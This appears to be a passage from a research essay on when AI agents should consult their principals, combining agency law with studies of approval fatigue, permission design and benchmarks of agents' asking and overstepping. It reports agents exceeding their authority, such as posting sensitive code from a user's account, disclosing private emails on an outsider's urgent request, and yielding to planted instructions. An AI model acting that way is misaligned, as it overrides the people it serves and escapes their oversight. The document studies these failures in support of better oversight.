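If the user can correct the result later, the agent can also learn what they want by acting. Suppose a grower asks for a sales report and the agent does not know whether she wants it by variety or by field. It can send one version, and she will say so if she wanted the other. The value of acting now therefore includes the value of a second attempt, minus the trouble of correcting the first. Asking first may save her no effort, since she would have to answer the question, whereas she has to reply to the report only if the agent guessed wrong.

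Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used ambiguous factual questions to compare conversations that ended with the assistant's answer to ones in which the user could correct it. With a small Llama model, a method called REVOIR was the only one that needed less clarification, counting both questions and corrections, once users could correct answers. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many. It also did about six percentage points better than always asking. The users were simulated, and real users may be less patient about correcting mistakes.

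Suppose somebody at the mail-order firm can reverse a $5,000 mistake the next day for $100. The expected loss is then 2% of $100, or $2, which is less than the $4 a question costs, so the agent should act without asking. But if one mistake in ten goes unnoticed until it is too late to reverse, the average loss per mistake is $590 and the expected loss is $11.80, so the agent should ask.

When an act is irreversible, the whole loss from a mistake counts in deciding whether to ask. If a mistake would destroy $1 million, a question that costs $4 is worth asking even when the chance of error is one in 100,000. No agent can reliably estimate a probability that small, so a principal would do better to require a question every time for irreversible acts above a certain size. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, similarly suggests stronger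 warnings or an extra confirmation where the consequences are hard to undo. Sometimes the agent can choose a reversible act instead, such as archiving old files rather than deleting them, and then the question may no longer be worth asking.

### Sending only the hard problems upward

Firms had to ration expert attention long before they had AI agents. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, explains management layers as a way to do this. Workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialised problem solvers, who learn only the rarer or harder ones. Experts therefore spend no time on routine cases. This arrangement makes sense when it is hard to find out in advance who can solve which problem.

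*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to a version of this model. Each person has a fixed amount of time and can solve problems whose difficulty is below their level of knowledge. For harder problems, they can get help, which takes the helper's time. The result is "management by exception", which Ide and Talamàs illustrate with a 1924 quote from Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." They assume that computing power is abundant compared with human time, so people are the bottleneck wherever people and AI agents work together.

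In such a hierarchy, the number of agents one person can support depends heavily on how many gaps the bottom layer can settle itself. Suppose each of the mail-order firm's agents meets 20 gaps a day. If the agents settle 95% of them, each sends one question a day upward, and a person who can answer 160 questions a day can support 160 agents. If they settle only 90%, the same person can support 80.

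Garicano's model is an imperfect fit for gaps in instructions. Its workers know when they have failed to solve a problem, but an agent that guesses wrongly about its principal's wishes may think it has succeeded. The people at the top of his hierarchy are also there because they know more, whereas a principal may know less than the agent about fruit or freight and still be entitled to choose. An agent that escalates only what it finds difficult would ask about a complicated shipping route but not about giving $10,000 to a charity, because the donation takes no skill.

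### People who approve without reading

All these calculations make asking look better than it is if the person who answers isn't paying attention. The best recent evidence concerns coding agents, which often need permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people see so many requests that they stop looking closely at what they approve.

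According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission requests. That alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably safe. In a more telling test, researchers gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one of each tester's permission requests with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

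Anthropic used the study to justify replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Still, neither fact easily explains the decline during a session. An automated check also can't replace every question. It may recognise a command that destroys data, but it has no better evidence than the agents about whether the firm's owner wants to accept opened goods.

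*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so an agent should be cautious about treating them as evidence of what the user wants. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the system had approved actions automatically, in some cases because users had turned off approval requests to avoid hundreds of them per session. In 31, the request did not tell the user what the command would do.

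If people answered the mail-order firm's questions as carelessly as the testers did, *r* would fall from 1 to 0.136, and the smallest loss that justifies a question would rise from $200 to about $1,470. At the late-session rate of 5%, it would rise to $4,000. So each trivial question costs $4 and probably also lowers the value of the important questions that follow.

People do better with some kinds of question than with others. The Claude Code users who rejected 3% of permission requests rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. In Yan's (2026) study of everyday tasks, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who approved or refused each of 18 actions blocked about 60% of those that went beyond the assigned task. Yan's requests were few, and each described an action, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, in plain language.

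### Four ways to ask less

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that commercial agents often let users choose only between frequent requests and an automated reviewer they have little control over. A firm that designs its own arrangements has other options.

| Method | How it saves attention | Control the principal gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Batching | One sitting covers many questions | Timing, and some scrutiny of each item |
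| Standing instruction | One answer settles a whole class | Cases the principal did not foresee |
| Spending limit | Small decisions need no question | Everything below the limit |
| Timed default | Work continues without a reply | The outcome whenever the principal misses the message |

Batching questions works best when they are alike. If the firm sorts its 100 expensive questions into ten groups of ten, and each group takes three minutes for the first question and thirty seconds for each of the rest, the person needs 75 minutes instead of five hours. Approving a plan is another form of batching. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some systems have users approve a plan instead of each step, which means users give up control over how the agent carries it out.

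A batch can also come too late, because some mistakes spoil every later step and leaving all checking to the end can mean redoing most of the work. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes during long tasks. The study used a model to place checks at intermediate points so as to minimise the expected total time. These checks shortened the tasks by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

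**Standing instructions** help most when the same gap keeps coming back, as with the opened goods. They help only if the agents follow them and the principal is willing to decide in advance. Yan had 35 people each set four rules, one each for spending, sending messages, deleting, and reading private data, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but did not reliably reduce total time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

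The people with rules also blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond the task than the people asked to approve every action. Participants were asked about most of the actions that got through, and approved them. The study does not establish why, but they may have relaxed because they thought their rules had already filtered the actions. Assignment was also not fully random, because Yan recruited extra participants for the group with rules.

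People may also write rules that are too broad. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written rules that let it run some commands without asking, and Anthropic found that many of these rules permit practically any command.

Spending limits are easy to state and to check. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, describe a support agent that proposes a credit for a customer. The amount is above a set threshold, so a person reviews it. The reviewer raises it above a second threshold, so another person reviews it too. In the mail-order firm, the formula suggests a limit of $200, the loss at which asking saves as much as it costs.

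However, a limit on single decisions would miss the opened goods, which cost $50 each but $100,000 together. The firm also needs a daily limit on the total for each kind of decision. Money is a poor measure of some losses, such as a deleted customer file, so limits on what an agent can reach are also useful. According to Anthropic figures reported in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a sandbox, which confines an agent to part of a computer system, cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. A sandbox protects the user only if somebody has set its boundaries correctly.

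**Timed defaults** let an agent announce that it will take a certain step at noon unless it hears otherwise. They limit the harm from delay, but *r* falls if the principal often misses messages. A sensible default is a holding action or something easy to reverse, which may not be the option the agent prefers. An agent should not be able to sell half an estate because nobody answered an email it sent on Friday evening. Shahid and colleagues also want records to distinguish a deliberate refusal to decide from silence or a timeout. Otherwise an owner who was asleep may later appear to have left the matter to the agent.

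### The principal's right to decide

One objection to the formula is that it measures a question's value only by the losses the question prevents. A broker who followed it and could predict a shareholder's vote almost perfectly would never ask her, even if she wanted to make the decision herself.

One reply is to add a term, *v*, for the value to the principal of making the decision in person:

*r* × *p* × *L* + *v* > *c* + *d*

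Since *v* does not depend on the chance of error, even a perfect predictor would have to ask when *v* is large enough. This fixes the formula in theory, but agents that estimate *v* would be deciding how much their principal's right to decide is worth. The principal therefore has to set *v*, and the practical way is to list matters on which agents must always ask, such as votes, gifts and the sale of land. The cost rule can then govern the rest. The Swiss list of acts that need special authority works in much the same way.

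Yan's participants kept the decision for themselves in 81% of their rules. This may seem to support the objection, but they may not have known what they would want until they saw the case. They also rated their sense of control about as highly as people in the other groups did, even though they let through more actions that nobody had assigned.

Asking more questions protects the owner's right to decide only up to a point. An owner who clicks "approve" 2,000 times a day has formally decided 2,000 matters but probably thought about very few. If the owner instead reserves ten kinds of decision and has time to read each question about them, the agents settle far more on their own, but the owner actually decides the reserved matters.

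The owner should also set, or at least check, the estimates of *p* and *L* for each class of decision. Agents that underestimate either will ask too rarely, and the owner is unlikely to notice because they receive no message when an agent doesn't ask.

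## Who has to be asked in an organisation run by AI agents

The mail-order firm's owner can reserve ten kinds of decision, but the agents will still have questions about the rest. In a firm with several layers, such questions usually go to a superior, and in an AI-run organisation the superior may also be software. An agent can then ask, get an answer and act on it without any person knowing. Whether the agent has asked its principal depends on who the principal is and who can speak for them.

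### A superior is usually another agent

DeMott has a version of the menagerie example in which a company owns the animals, so the company is the principal. Suppose its operations director tells the manager to buy no more horses. She gives the order, but she works for the company just as the manager does. Lawyers call them co-agents, meaning agents with the same principal.

The manager must still obey the director. Under section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent's duty to follow instructions also covers those from "persons designated by the principal", and the company has designated the director. If a horse dies, the manager can therefore ask her about a replacement and can normally rely on the answer.

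Her answer counts only on matters the company has given her authority over. If she is in charge of feed and repairs but not of buying animals, she can't decide about the horse and should pass the question to someone above her. The manager also has to interpret her orders according to the company's interests, not hers. If she tells him to buy the replacement from her brother at twice the usual price, he has good reason to ask someone above her.

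The chain of authority ends with the board of directors. Delaware's company statute puts a corporation's business under the board's direction, but boards meet only about six to ten times a year, according to an article quoted by the Delaware Court of Chancery in *In re McDonald's* (2023). So agents answer almost every question inside a company. Even the directors only speak for the company, which is the principal, so no one could obey a rule that only the principal may answer questions.

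### Subagents

A subagent is someone an agent appoints to do part of the work the agent has agreed to do for its principal. For example, a cold store that sells pears for a grower might hire a fruit broker to find buyers. Under the American Law Institute's section 3.15, the store needs authority to appoint the broker, and it is responsible to the grower for what the broker does. The broker is an agent of both the store and the grower.

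Cheong, Hua and colleagues write in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the law treats each link in a chain as a principal and an agent. This is true of the grower, the store and the broker, but not of the menagerie's director and manager, who both have the company as their principal.

A broker who wonders whether the grower would take a low price can reasonably ask the store first, because it hired him and may know. But according to *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, a subagent must put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed it. If the buyer is the store's own juice factory, the store benefits from a low price, so the broker needs an answer from the grower herself.

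### When a firm counts as knowing what its agents know

Perhaps an agent need not tell its principal something that the law already treats the principal as knowing. The law "imputes" an agent's knowledge to the principal when the knowledge matters to the agent's work. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, gives the example of a collector, Isabella, whose agent Bernard sells one of her paintings as a Vermeer. Bernard knows it is a forgery, but Isabella does not. The law treats her as if she knew, so the buyer can sue her for fraud.

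Imputation works only upwards, from agent to principal, so Bernard does not count as knowing what only Isabella knows. It also has an exception for agents who act against their principals. If a seller bribes Bernard to hide a defect in a property he is buying for Isabella, the law does not generally treat her as knowing about the defect.

DeMott justifies the rule mainly by the incentives principals would have without it. Isabella could pay Bernard only for completed sales, make clear that she dislikes bad news, and keep the money whenever the buyer failed to discover the truth. DeMott thinks the argument is at least as strong for organisations, which could otherwise leave awkward facts with employees who do not deal with the outsider concerned.

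However, imputation exists for the benefit of outsiders. It affects the principal's legal relations with third parties, not those between principal and agent, as DeMott and Tan (2025) explain in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*. Suppose the mail-order firm's returns agent learns that a heater model has caught fire in several homes, and tells nobody. A customer later injured by one of these heaters might argue that the firm knew of the danger, but that would not mean the agent had told the owner. If it did, no agent could ever break the duty to report, because the principal would count as having been told everything the agent knew.

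Even the customer's argument is uncertain when the agent is software. Kleinberger (2011) says that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in law, and on that view the firm has no agent whose knowledge a court could impute to it. A court might still treat the software's records as the firm's own files. It would have good reason to, because a firm can use software to avoid knowing things at least as easily as it can use employees. For instance, the law does not impute to a principal facts that a human agent has forgotten by the time the agent acts. A firm could try to exploit this rule by wiping its AI agents' memories after every task.

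### When one AI agent answers another

Suppose a customer wants to return headphones she has opened. The returns agent's instructions don't mention opened goods, so it asks a manager agent, which tells it to accept them. By evening the firm's agents have accepted 2,000 opened items because of that answer, and no person knows the question came up.

There is a good case that the returns agent has done its duty. A warehouse clerk who puts the same question to her supervisor has asked the right person, and nobody expects her to ask the shareholders too. The Delaware Court of Chancery describes even a senior officer's duty to disclose information as a duty to tell "a superior officer or the board". The owner of the mail-order firm presumably set up the manager agent so that such questions would not take up her attention, but they still will if she must hear them all anyway.

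The reference in section 8.09 to "persons" whom the principal designates does not settle much, even though a manager agent is not a person. The owner can still tell the returns agents to follow whatever the manager agent decides. They would then be obeying the owner, as a clerk would be if she told him to follow a printed price list.

A more serious difficulty arises if the owner never mentioned opened goods to the manager agent or put it in charge of returns policy. The manager agent then has no more to go on than the returns agent had. A human supervisor in that position would have to ask someone higher up. If the manager agent answers anyway, the decision is made without the approval of anyone entitled to make it. Its answer may not even be a useful second opinion, because the two agents will probably make the same guess.

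These arguments are partly about different agents. The returns agent may have met its duty by asking the superior the owner chose, while the manager agent failed in its duty by answering a question it should have referred upward. For the firm as a whole, the test should be whether the answer is based on something said by a person entitled to decide.

If the owner told the manager agent in March to accept opened goods, it is only passing on her instruction. If she put it in charge of returns policy with a budget of $10,000 a month, it can make the choice itself within that budget, much as Kent could choose the meat. The case is harder if she said only "supervise the returns agents". That might let the manager agent decide how to handle an angry customer but not set a new policy for all customers. Under section 2.02, the manager agent's authority would depend on what it could reasonably understand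 her to mean. A wrong policy would repeat the same mistake with every customer, which is a strong reason to read her words narrowly.

An AI agent that answers another should say whether its answer rests on an instruction from a named person, a power that somebody gave it, or its own guess. If it is a guess, the question is still open. Without such a record, an answer can look more authoritative each time one agent passes it to another, and the owner cannot later find out who decided.

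An agent that asks must also check who is answering. Cheong and colleagues describe tests by Shapira and others in 2026 in which an AI agent recognised that it should consult its owner before doing what somebody else wanted with its files, and then did it anyway. In the same research, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing private data after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. Cheong and colleagues say such failures happen partly because an agent cannot cryptographically verify who its legitimate user is and processes everything it reads in the same way, whatever the source. A manager agent's messages also arrive as text, so an outsider who imitates or misleads the manager agent may be able to approve actions in the owner's name.

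### Warning signs that have to travel upward

A manager agent with full authority over refunds may still learn things that a person needs to know. *In re McDonald's* concerns the corresponding duty of human officers. Shareholders sued David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, alleging that he had harassed employees himself and failed to respond properly to signs of widespread sexual harassment at its restaurants. He argued that under Delaware law only directors, not officers, had a duty of oversight.

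The Delaware Court of Chancery rejected this in January 2023. It reasoned that directors depend on officers for information, and that the state's Supreme Court had already held that officers owe the same duties as directors. Officers are also agents. Under section 8.11 of the third *Restatement* of agency, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the principal would want or that are material to the agent's duties. This covers facts the agent should know as well as those it knows.

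According to the court, officers must try in good faith to set up systems that bring them the information they need. They must deal with any "red flags" they see or report them to more senior officers or the board. The duty is generally limited to an officer's own area, but an officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot dismiss it as "not in my area". Officers are liable only if they acted in bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness.

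The ruling did not decide whether Fairhurst had done anything wrong, because at that stage the court had to assume that the shareholders' factual allegations were true. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher's memorandum *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023), the court dismissed the suit on 1 March. The board normally decides whether to bring a claim that belongs to the company, and shareholders can bring it only if they show that asking the board would be futile or that it wrongly refused. Because a dismissal on demand futility grounds concerns who may sue, it leaves the reasoning about officers' duties intact.

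In *Tower Air* (2005), one of the precedents the court discussed, an airline's director of safety told its officers about problems with aircraft maintenance. The trustee who sued the officers alleged that they did nothing about the problems and, separately, that they failed to tell the directors. A federal appeals court allowed the first claim to go ahead because it could explain such inaction only as bad faith, but it was "less sure" about the second. So a person who receives a serious warning must at least act on it, but it is less settled when they must also pass it on.

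The mail-order firm's manager agent could stop a warning in the same way by handling each report of a burnt heater as a routine refund. The officer in charge of product safety would then see no red flags. *McDonald's* concerns human officers, not software, but it gives this officer a reason to find out what the software does with these reports. She could require the agents to send every report of injury directly to her as well as to the manager agent. If this rule missed some cases, she would still have made the good-faith effort the court requires.

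### When nobody can answer

Under the American Law Institute's section 3.07, when an individual principal at the top of the chain dies, the agent's authority ends once the agent has notice of the death. A broker who learns that the owner of an estate has died cannot go on selling it by guessing what she would have wanted. If the principal loses mental capacity instead, a document she signed earlier can keep the agent's authority alive, but she can no longer answer questions.

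Trustees face this problem more often, because a trust commonly continues for decades after the death of the settlor, the person who set it up. Under section 167 of the second *Restatement* of trusts, also by the American Law Institute, a court can permit or direct a trustee to depart from the terms of the trust if, because of circumstances the settlor did not know of or anticipate, following them would defeat or substantially impair the trust's purposes. A trustee who knows or should know of such circumstances can be liable for not applying to the court. In an emergency, or what the trustee reasonably believes to be one, the trustee may depart from the terms without permission if there is no opportunity to apply first.

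Suppose a grower leaves her orchards in trust for her grandchildren and forbids the trustee to sell land or borrow money. Twenty years later disease kills most of the trees, and the trust can no longer pay its bills. The trustee should ask a court for permission to sell some of the land. But if a river is about to flood the orchards on a Saturday night, he may borrow money to hire pumps without waiting for a judge.

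This resembles the German rule on departing from instructions, except that a judge takes the place of the principal. The judge cannot report what the settlor would say now, and instead decides according to the purposes of the trust. But the trustee must still ask someone independent, even when he is confident of the answer.

If the only human owner of an AI-run company dies, its agents are in a different position from the broker, because their principal is the company, which still exists. Her death does not by itself end their authority. Her executor or heirs can normally arrange for a new director, but this may take weeks, during which nobody may be able to answer the agents' questions. Until then, the agents should keep to their existing instructions and to holding actions. They probably cannot apply to a court in their own name, so the owner would do well to name a person, such as her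 solicitor, whom they must contact if she stops answering.

### Whether agency law fits AI agents

Scholars disagree about how far rules made for human agents can guide software, and their positions imply different answers about whom an AI agent should ask.

Desai and Riedl treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" rather than applying it directly to software, and they look to computer science for ways to meet it. One way is to limit what an AI agent can do through the API, the interface one program uses to make requests of another. They would also use an agent's duty of loyalty in value alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human values. On this approach, the AI should serve users and ask them, and engineers can make sure it asks. For example, a bank's payment interface could refuse any order above $200 until the owner herself confirmed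 it, whatever a manager agent had said.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on agency law and the economics of delegation. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, and asks whether the agent must seek the user's consent along the way, how often, and whether it may delegate work to other agents. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on systems that make many decisions quickly, for reasons people cannot interpret. Kolt instead proposes several principles, including visibility. If visibility extended to messages between AI agents, the mail-order firm's owner could at least see that one of the agents had settled the policy on opened goods.

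Lee (2025) sees the developer as the main difficulty in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*. The company that builds an AI agent has "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what the agent does for its user. Lee calls such companies shadow principals and argues that agency law lacks adequate tools to deal with them, but would adapt the law rather than abandon it. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wu and others that shows how this influence can work. Most of the 23 language models in the study recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A user whose agent made such a choice would not know there had been anything to ask about. Lee's analysis therefore suggests that an agent should ask its user whenever its developer has a stake in the answer, even if the developer's settings already supply one.

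Cheong and colleagues are the most sceptical of applying agency law to AI systems. They think it is indeterminate who the principal is, because those who train the model, host it, build an application around it and use it all shape its behaviour. *Agents Aren't Agents* calls a transplant of agency law "misleading" and argues that an AI system cannot even be a subagent, because it has no assets to pay damages and because developers' instructions override those of users.

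These objections seem stronger on liability than on whom to ask. Suing a program would not help the grower, but she owns the fruit, and a program can still send her a question. The principal is also easier to identify inside a firm that uses AI agents for its own business, because the people who run the firm have the right to direct the work, whoever trained the model.

The sceptics' own solution would make the duty to ask stricter in one respect. *Agents Aren't Agents* treats the company that provides an AI service as the legal agent. Its example is LitAI, an imaginary literary agency whose software offers new authors' books to publishers. Suppose a publisher makes a low offer, and LitAI's negotiating program asks another LitAI program whether to accept. If LitAI is the agent and the programs are merely its tools, LitAI has consulted only itself and must still ask the author.

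## How often AI agents ask, and what they are told about asking

Whether LitAI's software would ask the author depends largely on the language model inside it. The companies that build these models publish documents describing how they want the models to behave, and researchers have begun to test how often the models ask before acting.

### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. It applies to the general-access models. Some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it, so a firm using one can't assume that every part applies.

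OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models must "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, the revision also adds a section on human oversight, which instructs the model to remain correctable, to make errors and risks visible, and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

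OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an explainer from before the revision, is more specific about agents. OpenAI expects the model to fill in details missing from its instructions on its own, while carefully controlling real-world side effects. This approach probably survived the revision, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice.

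OpenAI's approach is closer to section 2.02 of the American *Restatement*, which lets an agent act on a reasonable understanding of what the principal wants, than to the Indian duty to seek instructions in cases of difficulty. Its concern with side effects partly serves the same purpose as the law's concern with whether an act is important or irreversible. An agent told to tidy a firm's files could choose the folder names itself, but it should ask before deleting anything. A model that stays correctable also lets the principal exercise the right to give new instructions at any time.

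Under the law, it also matters whether the agent can reach the principal and how much time there is. Good judgment presumably includes both, but a model told to use its judgment has to decide how much each should count, and two models may decide differently. Worked examples could reduce this difference. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new ones, several considerations already settle the answer, so they teach little about difficult cases.

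Anthropic writes that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect" the constitution's ideals, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI as admitting that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### When models judge whether to ask

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests models on 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario has a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model must choose whether to act, ask for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?"), ask for a missing fact ("Which of the two reports do you mean?"), or refuse. The European draft code makes a similar distinction between requests for a direction and requests for information.

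Most of the scenarios come in 48 matched pairs, each meant to differ in only one feature: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether somebody can undo the action, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. The agent proposes to move a thumbnail image to the Trash in one version, where it can be restored for 30 days, and to delete it permanently in the other.

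Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times. Three computer-science students who had not helped build the benchmark also judged the scenarios, and at least two of them agreed on an answer in 149. The first two columns of figures below compare the models' answers with the students' majority answers. The last two cover 48 of the scenarios and show how often the models asked the user something, first when judging a proposed action and then when doing the task themselves.

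| Model | Acted where the students would not (%) | Held back where the students would act (%) | Asked when judging (%) | Asked when acting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2 | 29.0 | 47.5 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3 | 23.5 | 40.0 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5 | 26.7 | 23.4 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3 | 20.9 | 23.3 | 16.3 |
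| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5 | 22.3 | 24.6 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8 | 22.0 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 19.4 | 19.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3 | 23.5 | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8 | 25.8 | 10.0 | 0.4 |

In scenarios where the students would have stopped, the models went ahead between 20.2% and 58.8% of the time, and three of them did so more than half the time. The models differed far less in how often they held back where the students would have acted.

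The students' answers are only a reference point, so not every such case is a mistake. The students were unanimous in only 79 scenarios, and each agreed with the other two about three-quarters of the time. In some cases the models seem to have been closer to the law. When a user asks an agent to review a calendar for conflicts and report what it finds, a lawyer would probably say the agent has no authority to move a meeting. In 12 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the user had requested the action, the models acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user had not requested it. But in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases, most of the students would still have acted.

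Models responded less consistently to the other features that matter in law. Depending on the model, making an action irreversible lowered the rate of acting by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65. These figures are rough, since 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. The benchmark has no pairs designed to vary whether the user could be reached or how urgent the matter was, so it leaves out half of what a court would consider in an emergency.

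High agreement with the students can also mislead. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that asks or acts depending on whether it finds certain words, such as those that suggest risk. It agreed with the students in 69.1% of scenarios, more than eight of the ten models did. But its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models responded as intended in 46% to 71% of them. The rule is a deliberate trick, since Pochampally wrote it after seeing the scenarios, but it shows that a firm choosing a model by its agreement score could end up with one that ignores whether a deletion is permanent.

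The wording of the question also affects how often a model chooses to act. Presenting the same 48 scenarios in different but equivalent ways changed how often GPT-OSS-20B chose to act by up to 52.5 points, compared with at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8.

### When models have to act

For the last column of the table, the models received the scenarios as tasks, with 15 simulated tools and up to three turns. They no longer saw a proposed action, so they had to work out what to do. They always had a structured way to ask the user.

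Every model asked less often when it acted than when it judged. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 47.5% to 4.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the smallest, from 19.2% to 15.8%. The models' ranking also changed. Flash-Lite agreed with the students more than any other model when it judged, but asked less than almost any other when it acted. Sol, which had seemed one of the less careful models, asked about as often as Claude Opus 4.8.

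The experiment doesn't show why the rate dropped, because several things changed at once. The instructions for judging listed asking permission as an option, which may have reminded the models of it, but the instructions for acting didn't mention it. A model that chooses its own action may also pick a safer one that doesn't require asking, such as moving a file to the Trash. Depending on the model, between 60% and 84% of the runs used the tool that the judging version had proposed, so in many of the rest the agent may have done something more cautious. A low rate of asking therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent exceeded its authority, and it shows even less about the organisation the agent works for.

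Still, the drop suggests that asking an agent what it would do may not reveal what it will do. A firm could describe the warming fruit to its agents, be told that they would certainly consult the grower, and then find on Saturday that they had sold the fruit without doing so.

Pochampally also looked at the quality of the questions. In 227 runs that ended with a question, the user replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent then used the tool 97.5% of the time if it had simply asked for permission, 65% if it had offered an alternative, and 33.3% if it had asked about timing. The agents were mostly right to hesitate, because "yes" doesn't answer a question like "Now or tomorrow?" An agent is more likely to get an answer it can use if it asks a busy principal one clear question.

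### When the rule is explicit

Models do much better when a written policy determines whether they should ask. Pochampally tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 96 invented cases with such a policy. The models scored between 97.3% and 100%, averaging each one's accuracy on cases where it should act and cases where it should ask. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The models made no errors on 17 further decisions adapted from a retail customer service test, this time with working tools.

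A firm that wants its agents to ask before permanently deleting files should therefore say so in its standing instructions, because a model left to its own judgment may ignore whether an action can be undone, but it nearly always applies a clear rule.

But the tests were short and kept the policy in plain view, while real work may last for hours. Breaking an explicit instruction is one of the most common failures in the user complaints discussed below.

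DelegationBench is small, and its scenarios are synthetic, so they can't show how often such situations arise in practice. Its human answers come from three students with AI experience, who are too few and too unrepresentative to stand for people in general. Newer models may also behave differently. The finding that models ask less when they act is harder to dismiss, because it comes from comparing each model with itself and does not depend on the students' answers.

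### How often agents exceed their authority

An agent can ask rarely and still stay within its authority, so oversteps are worth measuring directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* with a benchmark called AuthorizationBench. They collected 44 real cases in which an AI agent went beyond what its user had asked for, turned each into a working simulation, and then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure on the agent to produce 286 tasks.

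For each task, the researchers wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions would exceed it. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post there from the user's account. In one run, it posted a reply containing sensitive code and then correctly explained the error, so it completed the task but exceeded its authority.

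The simulation doesn't block the forbidden action, but the agent can always finish the job without it. The agent can also contact the user, played by another language model, at any time. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working). This came to 6,864 runs.

The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one version of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one version of GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The rate was also 19.1% in runs where the agents completed the task successfully.

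Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from known failures and added pressures to overstep, so they go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. The rate for ordinary work could be much lower. It could also be higher, because the benchmark counts only forbidden actions listed in advance.

The comparisons between tasks are more informative than the overall rate. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under malicious instructions planted in the material they read (23.5% versus 17.6%). Ordinary pressure includes a vague instruction, an old order that no longer applies, and an approved route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Agency law deals with much the same situations, and they can arise in a firm without any attacker.

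### Whether asking keeps agents within bounds

Zhang and colleagues found that agents consulted the user before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The rate was lower in runs with consultation for all four models and all three harnesses. After adjustment for model, harness, level of effort and subject area, the odds of overstepping were 40% lower in runs where the agent consulted the user.

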